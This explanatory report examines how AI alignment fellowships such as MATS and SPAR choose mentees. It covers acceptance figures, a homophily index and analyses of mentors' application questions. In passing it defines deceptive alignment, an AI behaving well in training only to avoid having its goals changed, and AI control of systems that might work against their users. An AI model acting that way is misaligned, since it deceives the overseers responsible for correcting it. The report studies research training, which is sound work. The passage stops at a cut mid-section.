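# How alignment mentors come to select mentees who share their assumptions

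## How are mentees chosen in alignment research?

Alignment research is the study of how to get artificial intelligence systems to do what people intend, and how to prevent serious harm when they don't. Some of the work concerns today's chatbots and coding agents, and some concerns future systems that might pursue their own goals against their developers' wishes, possibly with catastrophic results.

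Alignment researchers disagree about what the alignment problem is. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe three concepts of alignment, each with its own research program, and argue that a step that promotes alignment under one concept can work against it under another. They attribute the conflict to different ideas of where the danger comes from and what would be good. An agenda here means a research program with its own view of what the alignment problem is and how to approach it. Its framing is the set of concepts and assumptions its followers use to describe the problem. Framings can differ widely. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, contrast AI safety researchers, who often attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, with AI ethics researchers,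 who attribute it to social and technical systems that perpetuate old inequities.

Newcomers often learn alignment research from a mentor who already has a research agenda. In a fellowship, the mentor usually also chooses the mentee, and so can choose people who already agree with them. It is hard to tell how often this happens, or whether it is bad, from the public record, most of which comes from a single program called MATS.

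### Fellowships as a way in

A fellowship of this kind offers a few months of research under an established researcher. MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. It was announced in 2022 as SERI MATS, with six mentors, to help aspiring alignment researchers enter the field by pairing them with people already in it. By August 2026, MATS reported 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors, and said that 75% of those who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. Some of them would have found such work without MATS, so the 75% overstates the program's effect, but it still gives newcomers good reason to apply.

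For the twelve-week cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200 along with housing, food, travel and money for computing. When MATS surveyed its alumni, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects and mentors on offer at MATS and three other programs, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. SPAR, which is remote and allows part-time work, has taken about 300 people in a single batch.

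### From the form to the offer

MATS divides its research areas into tracks, such as Empirical, Theory or Biosecurity. Each track contains several streams. A stream is one mentor or a small team with a shared agenda, and it has its own projects and mentees. MATS picks the mentors with help from outside advisors, in what it calls a "chain of trust".

*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* records the whole process for one applicant to the summer 2024 cohort. The applicant first submitted a short general form and a résumé. Some weeks later, MATS invited the applicant to choose among 40 mentors, who appeared in three batches. Ten of the 18 mentors in the first batch had written questions, with expected answers ranging from a few sentences to several hundred words. The applicant answered the questions of 13 mentors in all. A few mentors then sent further questions or a timed coding test. Interviews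 followed, most of them 15 to 30 minutes long. The applicant gives the example of a mentor interviewing nine people out of 200 for one place. Finally, each mentor sent MATS a ranked list, and MATS made offers from the top, moving down the lists as people declined.

Twelve mentors invited one applicant to interview and five accepted them, which the applicant later learned was unusual. The process took 31 hours, and the applicant ultimately went elsewhere.

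The process for the January 2027 cohort is similar, but with a major addition: MATS now screens applicants itself before any mentor sees them. The general form also comes with a 20-minute reasoning test. On the Empirical track, the screening involves one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, and the coding assessment alone takes three to five hours. According to MATS (2026), the summer 2026 cohort was the first to use central review, and previously each stream reviewed its own applicants. Applicants who pass the screening apply to as many streams as they like, answer each stream's questions and rank the streams. Mentors often add an interview or a work test, which is a sample research or engineering task. They then rank the applicants they want, and a matching process uses both sets of rankings to produce a single offer. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares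 the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

Figures for summer 2026, from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, give an idea of who does the rejecting.

| Step | Applicants | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 40% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 36% |
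| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

The central screen removed most of the applicants who were not selected, but mentors still passed over about three in four of the 804 who reached them. A companion page, MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, puts the number who reached mentors at 1,059, which would mean mentors passed over more than four in five. A mentor's preference for like-minded people could therefore have a large effect at this step.

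MATS was much less selective in its early days. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first program with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 4.3% is a share of everyone who entered the first stage; among those who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. MATS gives the range as 4 to 7% in its advice to applicants. The 126 offers in summer 2026 were 5.7% of applications, but that figure may use a different base, so it isn't good evidence that selection loosened. Completed applications rose from 1,184 in summer 2024 to 2,210 in summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*.

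A low acceptance rate makes it easier for mentors to select people who share their assumptions. A mentor who must take one applicant in three will probably have to accept some disagreement to get enough able people. If the mentor takes only one in twenty, they may well be able to fill every place with someone both able and like-minded, and never notice having made a choice between ability and agreement.

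### Four things a mentor and mentee may share

"Like-minded" is too vague to measure because it can refer to several kinds of similarity. A mentor and a mentee may both think that AI could cause a catastrophe and that preventing one is important. They may frame the problem in the same way, or bet that the same line of work will produce results sooner than the others. Garg describes fellowship projects as "more like a bet than a menu". Or they may only have read the same things, and so use the same vocabulary.

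A mentorship stream might focus on pragmatic interpretability, for example. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained AI model. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes the pragmatic kind as applying light tools to concrete safety problems rather than trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. One such tool is the probe, a simple detector trained on the model's internal activity. Proponents hope these tools will soon help catch problems such as hidden goals. Four people might apply to this stream.

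Four hypothetical applicants each have one thing in common with a mentor. An epidemiologist shares only the mentor's concern about AI. She is very worried that it will help somebody start a pandemic, but she has never thought about hidden goals, doubts that anyone can interpret a model's internals, and knows none of the papers. A philosopher shares the mentor's view that good behavior may conceal a model's goals, but worked this out alone, thinks disaster very unlikely, and would study the question with pen and paper. A software engineer at a bank shares the mentor's confidence in probes, having used them to find faults in a commercial model, but considers talk of a program's "goals" confused. A critic has read everything the mentor has published and believes that the worry, the framing and the method are all mistaken.

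Real applicants are rarely such clear-cut cases, but people can be concerned about AI risk without knowing the field's concepts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. In the abstract, Field reports that only 21% had heard of the term, which is hard to reconcile with the 63%, but on either figure concern was far more common than familiarity.

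Some people share the concern but reject a premise of many alignment agendas. In the same survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% of respondents must have held this view and shared the concern, since 77% and 37% add up to 114%.

Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. If that holds among applicants, a mentor who tests for vocabulary will tend to select people who share the concern, whether or not the mentor means to. The survey gives little support for more detailed conclusions, because only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and just 9% of those who replied were safety researchers.

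### Homophily, and how to measure it

Sociologists call people's tendency to form ties with others like themselves homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviews decades of research on it and distinguishes similarity of status, such as age, race or education, from similarity of values, attitudes and beliefs. Shared views about alignment are an example of the second kind.

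*Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (Kossinets and Watts, 2009) distinguishes two reasons similar people end up together. Induced homophily is the similarity that random mixing within the available group would produce. For example, if high school teachers are mostly women and investment bankers mostly men, people in both jobs will mostly know colleagues of their own sex, even if none of them cares about a colleague's sex. Choice homophily is any similarity beyond that, and it comes from preference. A mentor who chooses mentees at random will still get like-minded ones if only like-minded people applied.

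In a fellowship organized by streams, applicants are very likely to select themselves this way, because they can read about a mentor's agenda before choosing where to apply. Many also seem to get a stream they want. Of the 108 people who accepted a MATS offer in summer 2026, 66 went to one of their top three streams, including 40 who went to their first choice. MATS did not ask why they preferred those streams, at least in this analysis. Agreement with the mentor is an obvious possible reason, but so are the mentor's reputation and the prospect of a job.

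Kossinets and Watts warn that homophily due to preference is hard to separate from homophily due to opportunity, since the group a person chooses from is itself the product of earlier choices. They followed the email of 30,396 people at an American university over one academic year and concluded that preference and opportunity reinforce each other, so that even a modest preference for similar people can grow over many rounds of choices into striking segregation. It is unknown whether the same happens in alignment fellowships. Kossinets and Watts also mention a third possibility, that people who know each other grow more alike. This makes the selection of mentees harder to study, because someone who spends three months on a mentor's project may come to agree with the mentor, and a survey of alumni would not show who had agreed from the start.

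There is a standard measure for the selection part. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2007), in *An Economic Model of Friendship*, credit it to the sociologist James Coleman, who developed it in 1958, and call it the index of inbreeding homophily:

(H − w) / (1 − w)

Here H is the like-minded share of the mentees a mentor chose, and w is the like-minded share of the pool. The numerator, H − w, is the excess over what a random draw would give on average, and the denominator, 1 − w, is the largest possible excess. If half the pool shares the mentor's framing (w = 0.5) and 80% of the chosen mentees do (H = 0.8), the index is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, or 60% of the way from a random draw to complete sorting. A value of 0 means no sorting beyond the pool's makeup, 1 means every mentee shares the mentor's framing, and a negative value means the mentor chose fewer like-minded people than a random draw would give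 on average.

The correction for the pool makes a visible difference. In one American high school that Currarini and colleagues describe, white and black students each had 85% of their friendships within their own group. White students made up 51% of the school and black students 38%, so the index is 0.69 for white students and 0.76 for black students.

The result, however, depends on which pool is used for w. Suppose the 50% in the worked example describes all applicants to the program, but 75% of applicants to this stream shared its framing. The result for the same mentees is only 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 when they are compared with the stream's own applicants. The framing is 30 percentage points more common among the mentees than in the program's whole pool, and 25 of those points come from the applicants' choice of stream and 5 from the mentor's choice of mentees.

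Even that 0.2 would not prove that the mentor prefers agreement. McPherson and colleagues point out that inbreeding homophily also includes the effects of other traits correlated with the one being measured. A mentor who selects only for experience with probes may get mentees who share the framing, because people with that experience tend to share it. And with about 120 fellows spread over about 100 mentors, H for a single mentor will often be 0 or 1, so the index is informative only when averaged over many streams.

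No published study has measured this index for views about alignment. The closest is by Roytburg and Miller, who classified 6,442 papers from twelve conferences as safety, ethics or a mixture. They found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people from the same camp, well above the share they got by shuffling the labels at random. But the 83.1% is H without subtracting w, and the camps are whole fields, so two safety researchers with incompatible ideas about alignment count as a matching pair.

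## What do mentors' written questions and reading lists ask applicants to accept?

Several alignment mentors have published the written questions they set applicants. An outsider can use them to work out what an applicant had to know, what they had to take for granted, and whether someone who disagreed with the mentor could have written a good answer. The marking is not public, so an outsider can only guess whether the mentor would have given that answer a good mark.

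Applicants can take a premise for granted in an answer without believing it, just as an atheist can do very well on a theology exam. But the atheist has to learn the theology first, and may not see much point in doing so.

Applicants' answers to mentors' questions mattered a good deal in the early cohorts. According to *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, the program's call for applications, the organizers judged applicants separately for each stream, based on their answers and earlier research.

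### Hubinger's questions about one paper

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, ran a MATS stream on deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training only to avoid being changed. MATS's *Deceptive Alignment* lists the selection questions from around the winter 2023–24 cohort. Applicants had to write two answers of 250 to 1,000 words, both drawing on a paper Hubinger co-wrote, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

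For the first answer, applicants summarized what they considered the paper's most important arguments without using its special terms, such as "mesa-optimization", the paper's own word for what happens when a trained model is itself an optimizer. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger explained the word as optimization "one level below" the level where people expect it.

A passable answer might go like this. Training repeatedly adjusts a program, keeping the changes that improve its score. This may produce a program that searches for ways to reach some goal. That goal may differ from the one the developers scored it on, because two different goals can lead to the same good behavior in training but different behavior later. A program that understood its situation might also behave well during training only to keep anyone from changing its goal.

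An applicant has to understand the paper to write this, but doesn't have to believe it, and knowing the vocabulary doesn't help. The critic from the earlier example, who has read everything and thinks it all mistaken, could do very well, perhaps better than an admirer who is used to relying on the terms. The task does assume that the paper contains important arguments, but an applicant who thinks those arguments are wrong can still consider them important because they are influential.

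For the second answer, applicants chose one of three essay topics. The first was to say which argument in the paper is most likely to be wrong, and why. This invites disagreement, and to answer it, even someone who accepts the whole paper has to look for its weakest point.

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. A skeptical applicant could have objected that a trained network may not do this. Hubinger told the AXRP podcast that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define". The applicant could also have borrowed an objection from Alex Turner, another MATS mentor, who helped formulate shard theory. The theory describes learned values as many separate influences that become active in particular situations. By default these "shards" carry out strategies that worked in the past, and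 do no planning or searching of their own.

The second essay topic was whether most of the existential risk from AI comes from inner alignment, outer alignment or neither. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Outer alignment is the problem of giving a system an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that objective. An applicant has to grant that AI poses some existential risk, but it can be tiny, because the question is only about where most of it comes from. Someone who thinks the main danger is people misusing AI can answer "neither", but someone who considers the inner/outer distinction confused would have to spend the essay explaining why they can't answer the question as Hubinger put it.

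The third choice was to describe a way of training AI that would reduce inner alignment problems. The applicant has to accept that such problems are real enough to be worth reducing. The bank engineer who thinks it is confused to talk about a program's "goals" could write this essay only as an exercise.

But nobody had to write the third essay, so applicants needed to agree with no more than the least demanding option required. Hubinger would have seen which essay an applicant picked, and could have drawn conclusions from it.

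There was also an optional challenge question about deceptive alignment, which Hubinger described as difficult and recommended only to people who enjoy a challenge. Someone who doubts that deceptive alignment will happen is less likely to attempt the question. If solving it decided between two otherwise equal applicants, Hubinger could have unintentionally favored the one who thought deceptive alignment might happen.

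The projects allowed less disagreement than the questions did. Hubinger was open to anything from very empirical to very theoretical work, so a mentee could disagree about method. But the three suggested areas all came from papers or posts that Hubinger had co-written. One was "model organisms of misalignment", which means training a model to have a dangerous flaw to study it. Hubinger also warned mentees to expect pressure to explain how their work makes AI more likely to go well. A skeptic could have got through the application and then spent the whole program on a problem they didn't think was real.

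### Hebbar and Soares on the reasons for doom

In October 2022, Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares published a harder set of questions for their own stream in the winter 2022 cohort. Soares was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The questions were also a contest, and MIRI offered prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers. Applicants had to attempt the first or second problem and could leave the rest blank.

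| Problem | Task | Reading needed | Taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test a proposal for aligning AI against two or three of Yudkowsky's reasons for doom | Yudkowsky's list and at least one proposal | These arguments are a good test of a proposal |
| 2 | Given unlimited computing power, design an AI that makes as much diamond as possible | Little | The hard part of alignment remains when human values and computing limits are gone |
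| 3 | Summarize a research idea and what must be true of the world for it to work | 10 to 100 pages | Very little |
| 4 | Analyze one point from Yudkowsky's list or from two published responses to it | The list or a response | The debate is worth joining |

The most revealing problem is the first, in which applicants apply Yudkowsky's arguments to a safety proposal and a specific job for the AI. An applicant might pick "safety via debate", in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges, and the suggested job of guarding a diamond in a vault. One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that developers must succeed on their first attempt with a dangerously powerful system, because failure would leave nobody to try again. In about 250 words, the applicant explains what this argument means for the vault guard, whether it is valid, what exactly would go wrong, and where it has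 flaws or loopholes.

A skeptic might answer that an AI guarding a vault is too weak for its mistakes to be fatal, so its developers would get a second attempt. Someone who accepts the argument might object that such a weak system wouldn't protect anyone from the stronger ones that other people will build. Both are reasonable answers to the question as written. Hebbar and Soares asked which kinds of setups would make each argument invalid, so disputing a single argument was part of the task.

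Rejecting all the arguments is harder, because after analyzing them, the applicant had to take one and suggest a change to the proposal, or a research direction, that would get around it. An applicant who has shown that every argument they picked is invalid has nothing to get around. They would need to include at least one argument they found convincing, or pretend to be convinced by one.

The optional last part of the problem is also lopsided. Hebbar and Soares asked applicants who considered a proposal hopeless whether its fatal flaws had a single deeper cause, and to name the broadest class of proposals that these flaws rule out. They didn't ask the matching question about the reasons for doom, such as whether several of them fail because of one shared mistake. Applicants could have raised this unprompted, but the instructions gave more help to someone generalizing from the failure of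 proposals than to someone generalizing from the failure of Yudkowsky's arguments.

The second problem requires much less reading but depends more on a particular framing of alignment. Replacing human values with diamond removes the difficulty of saying what people want, and unlimited computing power removes the difficulty of building something practical. The remaining difficulty is making a very powerful system pursue one particular thing in the physical world. Many researchers at MIRI would say that this is the core of alignment. Someone who thinks the danger comes from reckless companies, or from the vagueness of human values, would say that Hebbar and Soares's puzzle leaves out the real problem.

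That person could still do well. The stated purpose was largely to test whether applicants can think concretely, ideally by writing detailed pseudocode (a program outlined in near-ordinary language). Applicants were to submit every difficulty they noticed, even if they found no solution. A mentor can fairly easily judge concreteness without considering what the applicant believes. But someone who already expects the problem to be very difficult will find it easier to list difficulties.

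In the optional fourth problem, applicants could read Yudkowsky's list, a response by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano or one by DeepMind's alignment team, and then write about any point on which they had thoughts, possibly one they disagreed with. Dissenters could therefore state their disagreements, as respected researchers had, but they still had to attempt the first or second problem.

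In winter 2022, people who didn't want to work within any mentor's agenda could also apply with their own research proposal. The organizers warned that this route would probably be more selective than applying to a mentor.

### Asking for criticism

Some mentors asked applicants for criticism directly. MATS's *Concept-Based Interpretability* sets out the questions of three mentors who admitted people separately.

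Erik Jenner asked applicants how promising or unpromising they considered interpretability or mechanistic anomaly detection as a direction for alignment research. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging cases where a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process, without requiring a human to understand that process. Mentioning both possibilities makes it easier for applicants to answer that the direction is unpromising. But Jenner also asked them to describe a possible task for testing anomaly detection methods, and a behavior of a neural network that they would be excited to understand. An applicant could argue that the direction is unpromising and still answer these parts, though it would be odd for someone with that view to apply to spend three months working on it.

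Stephen Casper's applicants had to write a critical perspective on any active area of AI safety research. They had to find a gap between the assumptions or methods of current research and what high-stakes safety would require in practice, and suggest ways to close it. This puts applicants who are satisfied with current research at a disadvantage. But a mentor who is unhappy with the field can ask applicants to criticize it and still get answers that agree with the mentor's own views. Casper has published long criticisms of interpretability research and could have found an applicant's similar criticisms especially perceptive.

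Jessica Rumbelow's questions required almost no alignment framing. In one, applicants had unlimited access to a model's outputs but not its internals, and had to say what they could find out about what the model had learned. She told them that there were no wrong answers and that they should spend no more than two hours. The epidemiologist, the philosopher, the engineer and the critic could all have tried this question, and the engineer would probably have done best.

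### Kosoy's mathematics problems

Vanessa Kosoy's agent foundations stream asked for even less agreement. Its selection questions were mathematical problems, according to MATS's *Agent Foundations*, from about 2024. Agent foundations is the attempt to describe mathematically what an agent is and when people could trust one. Kosoy's version, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims at a theory of agents that are approximately rational but have limited computing power.

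A mentor can check whether a proof is valid without knowing whether its author believes in the learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy also linked applicants to a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism, a central part of the agenda that deals with agents whose environment is too complicated for them to model exactly. A mentor who shows applicants criticism of the mentor's own work is probably not looking for simple loyalty.

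Kosoy's problems selected heavily for background. Kosoy wanted people who had proved difficult original theorems and knew fields such as functional analysis and the theory of computation. If mathematicians are more likely to think that alignment needs a mathematical theory, even a neutral test would tend to select mentees who share Kosoy's view. McPherson and colleagues raised the same problem about correlated traits.

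Applicants also knew Kosoy's opinion of the agenda before they saw any mathematics. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, Kosoy (2025) called it "our last best chance for solving the technical alignment problem". Applicants had to be seriously interested in alignment and at least considering it as a long-term career, but they did not have to share this opinion. A mathematician who thinks the agenda is one decent idea among many could meet every requirement, but might reasonably wonder how they would get on with the mentor.

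### Reading as a filter

A question that is fair to dissenters can still put them off if it takes a long time to answer. Casper assigned three readings for two answers of about 250 words each. Hebbar and Soares warned that their third problem required reading 10 to 100 pages, but it was optional and intended largely to find people good at explaining technical work.

Kosoy's public reading list for the learning-theoretic agenda is much longer. It includes about fifteen books on subjects such as probability, category theory and machine learning theory, often with recommended chapters. Kosoy admits not having read all of them cover to cover. Applicants don't have to finish the list before applying, but Kosoy has given them "bonus points" for knowing the fields it covers.

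Most of these books have nothing to do with alignment, so reading them is unlikely to make anyone agree with Kosoy about it. They are also useful elsewhere, so a rejected student who worked through a probability textbook has more to show for the time than one who worked through Yudkowsky's reasons for doom and thought them mistaken.

A simple calculation shows how the cost can select for agreement. Say that someone applies if

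p × V > c

where p is their chance of getting a place, V is what the place is worth to them, measured in hours of work they would give for it, and c is the number of hours the application takes. Suppose two equally able people each have a 10% chance. The first agrees with the mentor and would give 100 hours for the place, so applying is worth up to 10 hours. The second doubts that the research will be useful and would give only 40, so applying is worth up to 4. Both will answer a question that takes two hours. If the question takes eight, only the first will.

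The mentor in this example has no bias. If the doubter also expects a lower mark for disagreeing, p falls too, even if the mentor would have been delighted by it.

The effect on a whole applicant pool could be large. Suppose there are 1,000 potential applicants, half of whom share the mentor's framing. If 30% of those who share it do the reading and apply, but only 10% of the others do, the mentor gets 150 like-minded applicants and 50 others. A mentor who then chose at random would on average get 75% like-minded mentees. The index of inbreeding homophily would be 0 when measured against actual applicants and 0.5 when measured against all potential applicants. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

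The effort required also differs between applicants because some have already done the reading. An applicant who read *Risks from Learned Optimization* for pleasure two years ago only needs to write the answer. People who read alignment papers for pleasure probably agree with them more often than people who don't. This fits with Field's survey, in which the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the ideas.

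Mentors still have good reason to set the reading. Critics need to be informed, and a person who gets through 100 pages and still disagrees is likely to have better objections than one who has read a summary. Some people will also change their minds as they read, in either direction. A long reading list probably leaves a mentor with fewer dissenters but better ones, which may be worthwhile for a mentor with two places.

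There is very little direct evidence that reading or other application work drives dissenters away. When Kosoy announced the 2025 mentorship program, interest was modest, and Kosoy asked people who had considered applying and decided against it to say why. One person had put off the decision until after a course on learning theory. Another said that applying took considerable time and asked to see the list of projects first, and Kosoy then added examples. Neither mentioned disagreeing with the agenda, but people who think an agenda is hopeless don't usually follow its announcements, so they were unlikely to comment.

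In winter 2022 the MATS organizers told applicants that one strong application might be worth more than moderate applications to several streams. An applicant who follows that advice has to choose one agenda to study in depth, and will probably choose one they find convincing.

SPAR, by contrast, encourages people to apply to several projects. Its *Advice for applying* reports that 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The extra applications may not explain the whole difference, because keener or better-qualified people may also apply to more projects. Still, someone sending ten applications can more easily include a mentor they disagree with, unless that mentor requires 100 pages of reading.

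### What applicants meet in 2025 and 2026

Long essays about a mentor's own framing are harder to find in recent material. Hubinger's 2019 paper is no longer part of the application, at least for summer 2026. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a "megastream" in which researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations, apparently including Hubinger, share a single application. After the fellows arrive, mentors pitch dozens of projects, and fellows can also pitch their own. The fellows then have about a week to try projects before giving their preferences. An essay about one mentor's paper would make little sense in an application to all of them, and newcomers don't need to settle on a framing before being admitted.

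Applicants to Team Shard, the stream run by Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, could think shard theory is wrong and still meet every listed requirement. In MATS's *Team Shard*, the mentors ask for a quantitative background, machine learning experience, programming and the ability to write up results. They list no essay questions. Theory-minded applicants may help formalize shard theory, but the mentors are also open to any conceptually motivated experimental research that promotes the safe development of transformative AI.

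Turner and Cloud also recruit through their own page, which is mostly about past results, careful mentoring and weightlifting. In a testimonial there, one former mentee reports learning "how to form my own opinions about alignment". The mentors chose which testimonials to print, so this is better evidence of what they want to be known for than of what mentees usually learn. It suggests that they want applicants who value independence. The weightlifting may attract some people and put off others for reasons unrelated to alignment.

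Mentors in other recent streams ask for familiarity with their research area or enthusiasm for it. On the MATS page *Dan Mossing*, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic lists some familiarity with mechanistic interpretability as essential, along with research experience, statistics and curiosity. A summer 2026 stream on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users, is described in its listing as suited to people already interested in AI safety, ideally with knowledge of the control literature. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that wants a theoretical account of how neural networks produce their behavior, invited people to apply if one of its blog posts made them excited to work on its research direction.

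That last request selects for agreement more openly than anything else in these materials, but an applicant who reads one post and isn't excited has lost only half an hour. The resulting group may be just as like-minded as one selected by a long essay, but fewer people waste a weekend finding out that they don't belong in it.

Abram Demski, who runs an agent foundations stream, says an applicant's fit is "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Demski explains that a good mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting. This is sensible, but people with different framings will find different theorems interesting, so a mentor could mistake a difference of framing for a lack of philosophical skill.

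Kosoy's approach has changed little. The 2025 program would have tested applicants on several mathematics problems and admitted two to four people, but lack of funding prevented it. For 2026 Kosoy recruited through PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. The call had the same mathematics requirements and statement that the agenda is the last best chance. Participants choose from Kosoy's list of projects, which typically develop an existing idea within the agenda.

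SPAR tells prospective mentors that they decide what to ask applicants and whom to select. Its projects vary widely in how much a mentee has to accept. SPAR's *Research Projects* lists 137 projects for spring 2026. One is about how to monitor chip production if countries agreed to halt the development of more capable AI. A mentee could work on this while thinking such an agreement unlikely or even undesirable. Another project would build a detector for the internal signs of deception and power-seeking in AI systems, and a mentee who thinks no such signs exist would find the three months of work frustrating.

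Reading also counts at SPAR, though in a milder way. SPAR advises applicants to name the particular papers or topics that guide their interests, rather than write that they "follow discussions and read papers". This takes longer for a newcomer from another field than for someone who has been reading the papers for a year. Mentors can learn from the answer how familiar an applicant is with the field, and perhaps also which side they take in its debates.

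Mentors now have another reason to avoid take-home essays. MATS forbids applicants to use language models in their applications unless a task explicitly allows it, and monitors for such use. A current model can summarize *Risks from Learned Optimization* without its terminology, or write a thoughtful objection to it, in seconds. An unsupervised essay is therefore weaker evidence of what an applicant understands or believes than it was in 2022.

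The essays may never have mattered as much as applicants feared. The applicant to the summer 2024 cohort who answered 13 mentors' questions got interviews with only three of them, and received an offer from a mentor whose questions they hadn't had time to answer. The applicant concluded that relevant research experience mattered more than the written answers. This is one unusually successful person's experience, but it suggests that by 2024 some mentors were choosing mostly on other grounds, such as past projects, interviews and longer tasks like Neel Nanda's research test, which takes about 12 hours.

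## What do work tests and interviews select for?

A work test lets a mentor judge what applicants can do, as well as what they write about alignment. It can still favor people who agree with the mentor, especially if applicants choose their own problem and the mentor grades the choice.

### Nanda's research task

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. His stream runs its own admissions, based mostly on one long task.

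In the round that closed in August 2025, applicants chose an interpretability problem, worked on it for about 12 hours (20 at most), and sent Nanda a write-up of what they had learned. They could spend up to two more hours on a summary. General study beforehand didn't count toward the limit. Applicants could also submit interpretability work they had already done, but Nanda held it to a higher standard.

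For a sense of scale, one starter project Nanda recommends to newcomers builds on other researchers' work training probes to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. The newcomer trains similar probes on a more modern model, tries them in new settings, and looks for cases where they fail.

Nanda tells applicants a lot about what he wants. He publishes past successful write-ups, advice on approaching the task and a long list of suggested problems. His ideal application "teaches me something new" by testing a hypothesis about a model and explaining the evidence for and against it. He values clear writing, good taste, technical skill, truth-seeking, skepticism and pragmatism.

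About 32 applicants then join a paid five-week online program, with three weeks of part-time preparation and a two-week full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda chooses about eight, largely based on the sprint, for twelve weeks of in-person research. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, gave the same numbers for the next round. Before he commits to supervising someone, Nanda has seen far more of their work than a mentor could in a half-hour interview.

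Nanda's main argument for such a demanding task is that it finds promising people with unimpressive CVs. Five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had little previous experience of mechanistic interpretability. Of the 33 people whose backgrounds he listed from his four most recent cohorts as of August 2025, only 13 were graduate students, recent PhD graduates or postdocs in machine learning. The others included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. Almost all his recent fellows have been joint first author of a paper published at a leading conference.

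Nanda doesn't insist on credentials. It's harder to say whether his task finds ability better than credentials would, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants with the best résumés would have done under his supervision. Nanda calls the assessment "super noisy". In summer 2025, five people who missed the final eight found other mentors in the same cohort, and he helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. He seems to have had more capable people than places, so luck or preference may have decided between them.

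Twelve hours is also a lot to ask of someone who doubts the value of the research. Nanda tries to make the time worthwhile even for people he rejects, and some have told him they enjoyed the task so much that they decided to pursue a research career. He advises people not to apply if the task doesn't sound fun. The bank engineer from the earlier example, who likes probes, might really enjoy it, but the philosopher who prefers pen and paper would probably not apply.

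### Where taste enters the grading

Nanda uses "good taste" to mean choosing interesting problems and making good decisions. In *My Research Process*, he calls research taste "a key differentiator I look for" and argues that people mostly learn it. He also says it covers much more than choosing problems, because research is full of important decisions.

Many of these decisions have little to do with framing. An applicant who tries the simple method first, or suspects a bug when a result looks too good, is showing good judgment under any agenda. But Nanda also includes in taste a sense of which problems are important, and that sense depends on what someone thinks the field is for. An applicant who wants a complete account of a small network and one who wants a working lie detector will disagree about which experiment to spend a day on.

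Nanda's advice on learning taste makes taste even harder to distinguish from agreement with a mentor. He suggests that before each meeting, newcomers predict what their mentor will say, then compare their predictions with the mentor's answers. This is probably an efficient way to learn from an expert, but Nanda would think someone had worse taste if they had learned it this way from a mentor who disagreed with him.

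Experienced researchers don't share a single standard either. *TASTE* tests whether AI models can tell which of two empirical safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. The researchers first judged the proposals independently, then discussed them and revised their judgments. Only the revised judgments in which they reported strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the discussion more often than chance. AI models wrote the proposals, which may have been harder to tell apart than real applications. Still, the result suggests that an applicant's grade for taste depends heavily on the grader.

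Taste may also count for more as AI improves. Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, warns that models may soon trivially solve a take-home test that separates candidates well today. Nanda strongly encourages applicants to use AI for coding and writing, because he wants to know how well they would do research with the tools they'd have on the job. If models do more of the execution, applications will differ more in which question the applicant chose and how they judged the evidence, and those are the parts where a mentor's framing matters most.

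### Did the favored problems change with Nanda's views?

Nanda's views have changed considerably, so comparing his successive lists of problems could show whether the task changed too. An older MATS page, *AI Interpretability*, describes his team's focus as reverse-engineering the algorithms that neural networks learn. According to MATS, he has since mid-2024 become more pessimistic about this ambitious approach and more optimistic about pragmatic work on real safety problems.

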